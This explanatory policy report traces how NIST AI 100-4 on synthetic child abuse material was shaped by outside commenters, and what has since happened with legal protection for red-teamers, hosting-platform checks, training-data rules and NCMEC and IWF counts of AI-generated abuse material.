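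NIST's new passage on warning messages has at least three possible origins. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended such messages in April, as Redmiles and colleagues had in February. On 31 May, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties nonprofit, suggested in its *Comment on NIST AI 100-4* (2024) that NIST explore messages that appear when a request triggers a filter. The passage cites guidance from the Australian Institute of Criminology, but that citation doesn't establish where NIST got the idea.

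CDT also asked NIST to discuss existing hash databases, including StopNCII, a service for adult victims of intimate image abuse. NIST added a mention of StopNCII to chapter 5 in the final report. CDT wanted NIST to treat CSAM and intimate images of adults separately, since a sexual image of an adult may be consensual and legal. NIST kept the two in one chapter but added that safeguards may not work equally well for both, and that much adult nudity is consensual. CDT's concern partly conflicts with Thorn's advice, which a developer could follow by leaving adult sexual content out of training data. CDT warned that removing sexual content in general could harm free expression and make models worse at producing medical, educational or artistic material.

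The final report also adds a warning that ordinary "not safe for work" filters miss some explicit content, citing a May 2024 paper by the researcher Rachel Hong and colleagues. Hong commented on the draft on 2 June, according to NIST's list of submissions. This suggests that NIST picked up literature from commenters, which makes it more plausible that it took the paper on combining concepts from Thorn. It also shows that outsiders other than Thorn had something to offer on training data. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an advocacy group, also wrote twice, in February (van der Watt and Rousay, 2024) and again in June.

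In an October 2025 progress update, Thorn wrote that it was "invited to provide early feedback and deep guidance" on AI 100-4. This is consistent with NIST's statement in both versions that it had consulted stakeholders, and a private consultation would leave no public record. Early feedback is also consistent with the resemblances in the draft. But NIST had invited everyone to respond to its public requests, and Thorn doesn't specify whether it received a separate invitation or which passages it influenced. Thorn was also writing to publicize its achievements. It wrote of guidance "into this groundbreaking AI standard that helped shape new U.S. best practice", which could mean that either the guidance or AI 100-4 helped shape best practice.

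## What has become of the requests that NIST left open?

There has been little progress since November 2024, and most of it has come from outside NIST. The UK has passed a law that lets ministers authorize organizations to test models for CSAM. In the United States, OpenAI was still asking for legal protection for testers in April 2026. Platforms do not consistently assess models before hosting them, and the main new rules on training data are voluntary or still in draft.

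President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 and told agencies to review what they had done under it. AI 100-4 was never legally binding, so the revocation did not change its legal force. Slides made after the revocation about the initiative that Thorn and All Tech Is Human run still link to the final report on NIST's website. The British and European measures described below get their force from other laws. Senators have proposed new work for NIST. One bill would have it write practices for screening training data. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would have it develop standards for labeling AI-generated content.

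### Testing models lawfully

According to Thorn's *The ENFORCE Act* (2025), US federal law treats an AI-altered picture of a real child as CSAM, and prosecutors can use obscenity law against a wholly generated picture of an invented child. Federal law makes no exception for pictures produced during a test, as Mithani reported in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025). Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its possession law, but that exemption does not protect testers from federal prosecution.

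The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn explained in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (2024) that the Constitution limits prosecutions over computer-generated imagery. These limits do little to reassure testers, because they cannot know in advance whether a picture will resemble a real child. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that Thorn would do more red-teaming if it were clearer which parts of it are legally risky. Few companies discuss their testing in public, so it is hard to tell how many follow Thorn's advice on it.

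NIST warned in the final report that testers could break the law, but it has no power to grant them immunity. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow "safe harbor", a rule that protects people from prosecution if they meet certain conditions. The Department of Justice could also publicly promise not to prosecute, as it did in 2022 for good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. But a later administration could withdraw that promise. Companies can negotiate private agreements with the department, but Pfefferkorn doubts this would work for the whole industry.

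The main argument for an exemption is that offenders test these models freely while developers have to guess what the models can produce. Filtering the training data does not remove the need to test, since the models that Creţu and colleagues trained on filtered data could still draw children. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) asks states to protect good-faith red-teaming and asks federal policymakers for clear protections too. OpenAI would benefit from these protections, but so would anyone else who builds image models.

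An offender could pose as a tester to claim an exemption, so Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only a company's employees and contractors. That would keep out most impostors, but also independent researchers whom a company does not want to hire. In its October 2025 update, Thorn said outside assessments find problems that internal teams miss. Testing can also create pictures of real children, so an exemption would need strict rules on who may see and keep the results.

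Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people on Capitol Hill see safer red-teaming as a favor to large technology companies that deserve punishment. This objection is weaker, because Congress could protect the test and still hold a company liable for releasing a model that failed it. A narrow exemption with secure handling therefore seems justified, at least until developers have a reliable way to audit models without generating illegal images. The technique announced in July 2026 may eventually provide one.

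Several bills in Congress deal with related problems. The ENFORCE Act, which passed the Senate on 16 December 2025, would make penalties for AI-generated CSAM more consistent. It would also let prosecutors charge people for producing AI-modified CSAM even if they did not intend to distribute it. Testers normally have no such intent, so the change could increase their legal risk unless Congress exempts them. Thorn supports the bill, and its summary does not mention testers.

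The U.S. Senate passed the *Safe Cloud Storage Act* on 20 May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to Congress Docket's page on the bill. The bill would limit the liability of certain companies that store CSAM for the police. It would not help testers, but the Senate's vote suggests that senators will accept a narrow exemption for handling this material. After a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok, Pfefferkorn urged Congress to create an exemption for testing, in an opinion piece that Newser summarized.

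The UK chose to authorize particular organizations. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the government announced that ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities as testers, including the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds online abuse images and works to have them removed. Under a new offense described in the government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), anyone who adapts, possesses or supplies an AI model optimized to create CSAM faces up to five years in prison, but the Secretary of State can permit relevant organizations to possess one for purposes such as testing.

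This deals with impostors better than a general exemption would, since an offender cannot simply claim to be a tester. But the Act does not authorize anyone to test until a minister decides to use the power. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, and only some of its provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

### Assessing models before hosting them

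Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (2024), Thorn's first on its voluntary commitments, covers two companies. One of them, Civitai, runs a platform where people share image models, so its case best shows what became of Thorn's request to hosting platforms. Civitai told Thorn that it did not assess new models before people could download them and had not comprehensively checked the models it already hosted. It lacked automated tools and enough hardware to test every upload, but hoped to have a trial system later in 2024.

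Civitai relied heavily on users to report a model and supply evidence that it had produced the abusive image. It then removed or modified the model. It used hashes to block exact copies of removed models from being uploaded again, but it did not check whether copies were already on the site. It also offered some models only through hosted generation, as Thorn had recommended. It filtered users' requests to those models but had no automated filter on their output.

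Civitai said it had sent 72 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the first half of 2024. It could not say how many were about images generated on its service and how many were about uploads, and it did not yet have a count of the models it had removed.

The other company, Metaphysic, makes AI video for film studios and does not let outsiders use its models. It said it had audited all its datasets and separated sexual content from depictions of children. Its tool for detecting sexual content was about 95% accurate, but its age-estimation tools did worse. It had not begun regular red-teaming and planned to start in early 2025.

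Thorn rated each company on nine commitments:

| Rating | Civitai | Metaphysic |
|---|---|---|
| No current gaps observed | 1 | 4 |
| Some progress | 4 | 3 |
| Not started | 2 | 1 |
| Not applicable | 2 | 1 |

Thorn based these ratings entirely on what the companies told it in a survey and, in some cases, an interview, and did not verify the answers. Civitai received one rating of "no current gaps", for investing in research and safety technology, although it did not say how much it had invested.

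The eight largest or best-known signatories, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to report only once a year. In its October 2025 update, Thorn wrote that participating companies had removed hundreds of models built to create abuse images and blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content. It combined the companies' figures and again did not verify them. Thorn took the results as evidence that Safety by Design is effective, but a large number of blocked attempts may just mean that many people tried, and it doesn't show how many succeeded.

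Thorn also found that model-hosting platforms and search engines were still not consistently assessing uploads or delisting abusive tools, a year after Civitai had reported the same gap. The slides from Thorn and All Tech Is Human's initiative list obstacles including the legal ambiguity of red-teaming, a lack of standard test data, and a lack of methods that work on large numbers of models.

Independent checks would make the progress reports more convincing, especially since Thorn has financial ties to some of the companies. Amazon, for example, gives Thorn cloud credits and uses Thorn's Safer software. The STOP CSAM Act, a bill that Thorn supports, would require large online platforms to report every year on their Safety by Design efforts, but it might not cover smaller model-hosting sites.

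### Rules for training data

In 2024, Thorn led the creation of a working group at IEEE, the engineering association behind the Wi-Fi standard. The group is writing a *Recommended Practice for Using Safety by Design in Generative Models to Prioritize Child Safety* (project 3462), which would cover the development, deployment and maintenance of models. An IEEE recommended practice is guidance that companies don't have to follow unless a law or contract adopts it.

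The working group voted in September 2025 to send the draft to ballot, where a wider group of reviewers votes and comments on the text. IEEE's standards board must then approve the draft before it becomes a standard. Thorn's update gives little detail about the draft's contents, including whether developers would be asked to keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual content.

Thorn also contributed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Thorn wrote that its input helped secure requirements to document how companies remove CSAM from training data and to "treat CSAM as a systemic risk." The code's provisions are weaker than both claims suggest. Developers are asked to describe on a documentation form any methods they use to detect unsuitable data, with CSAM as one example,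 but the form does not itself require them to remove it. The safety chapter lists CSAM as an example of a risk that developers of the most capable models should consider, but not as one of the four risks they must always assess, which concern weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers can also decline to sign the code.

Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes the PROACTIV AI Data Act, which would direct NIST to publish voluntary practices for finding known CSAM in training data and give limited legal protection to developers who follow them. The protection would apply to civil lawsuits but not criminal charges, and would not cover intentional wrongdoing or serious negligence, according to Congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*. As of June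 2026, that page listed no progress since the bill's introduction in July 2025.

Amazon's experience shows why such practices would need to address accuracy as well as effort. In 2025, Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web, removed 1,098,047 possible instances of CSAM before training its models, and reported them to NCMEC. Human reviewers later confirmed only 4,376. Amazon retracted the other 99.6% as false positives and says it has since improved its detection. The scanning still kept thousands of abuse images out of the training data, and the harm came from reporting every match before anyone had checked it.

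Many developers may not scan at all. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, which Portnoff co-wrote, warned in 2025 that filtering for CSAM was still not universal and that many older models trained on unfiltered data remained available.

### How much AI-generated material is there?

The largest published number is also the easiest to misread. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports in 2025 with some connection to generative AI, compared with 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page breaks down the 2025 total:

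| What the reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's reports, which contained no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies said they found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | More than 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to a CSAM file without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
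| Other exploitation, such as through chatbots | More than 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but no detail on how it was used | More than 133,000 |

Amazon's reports concerned pictures it had found on the web, not pictures its models had made. Without them, the total is about 400,000, still roughly six times the 2024 figure. In announcing the PROACTIV bill, Senator Cornyn had already cited nearly half a million reports in early 2025 as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading. According to Pfefferkorn's later article for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Amazon had submitted about 380,000 of those, and none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material.

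A report can contain many files, and one file can appear in many reports, so NCMEC also counts files. Its staff labeled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. The companies that submitted reports had labeled just over 11,000, even though NCMEC added an option for this to its form in October 2023. Police therefore cannot rely on companies' labels to separate generated pictures from photographs of children who need help. NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM identified in 2024 and 2025.

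The IWF's numbers are much smaller because it counts only abuse images and videos that its analysts find online and assess. It identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, as Pandey reported in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). These figures are minimums because analysts cannot see what offenders generate and keep on their own computers. Some of the growth may also reflect where the analysts searched.
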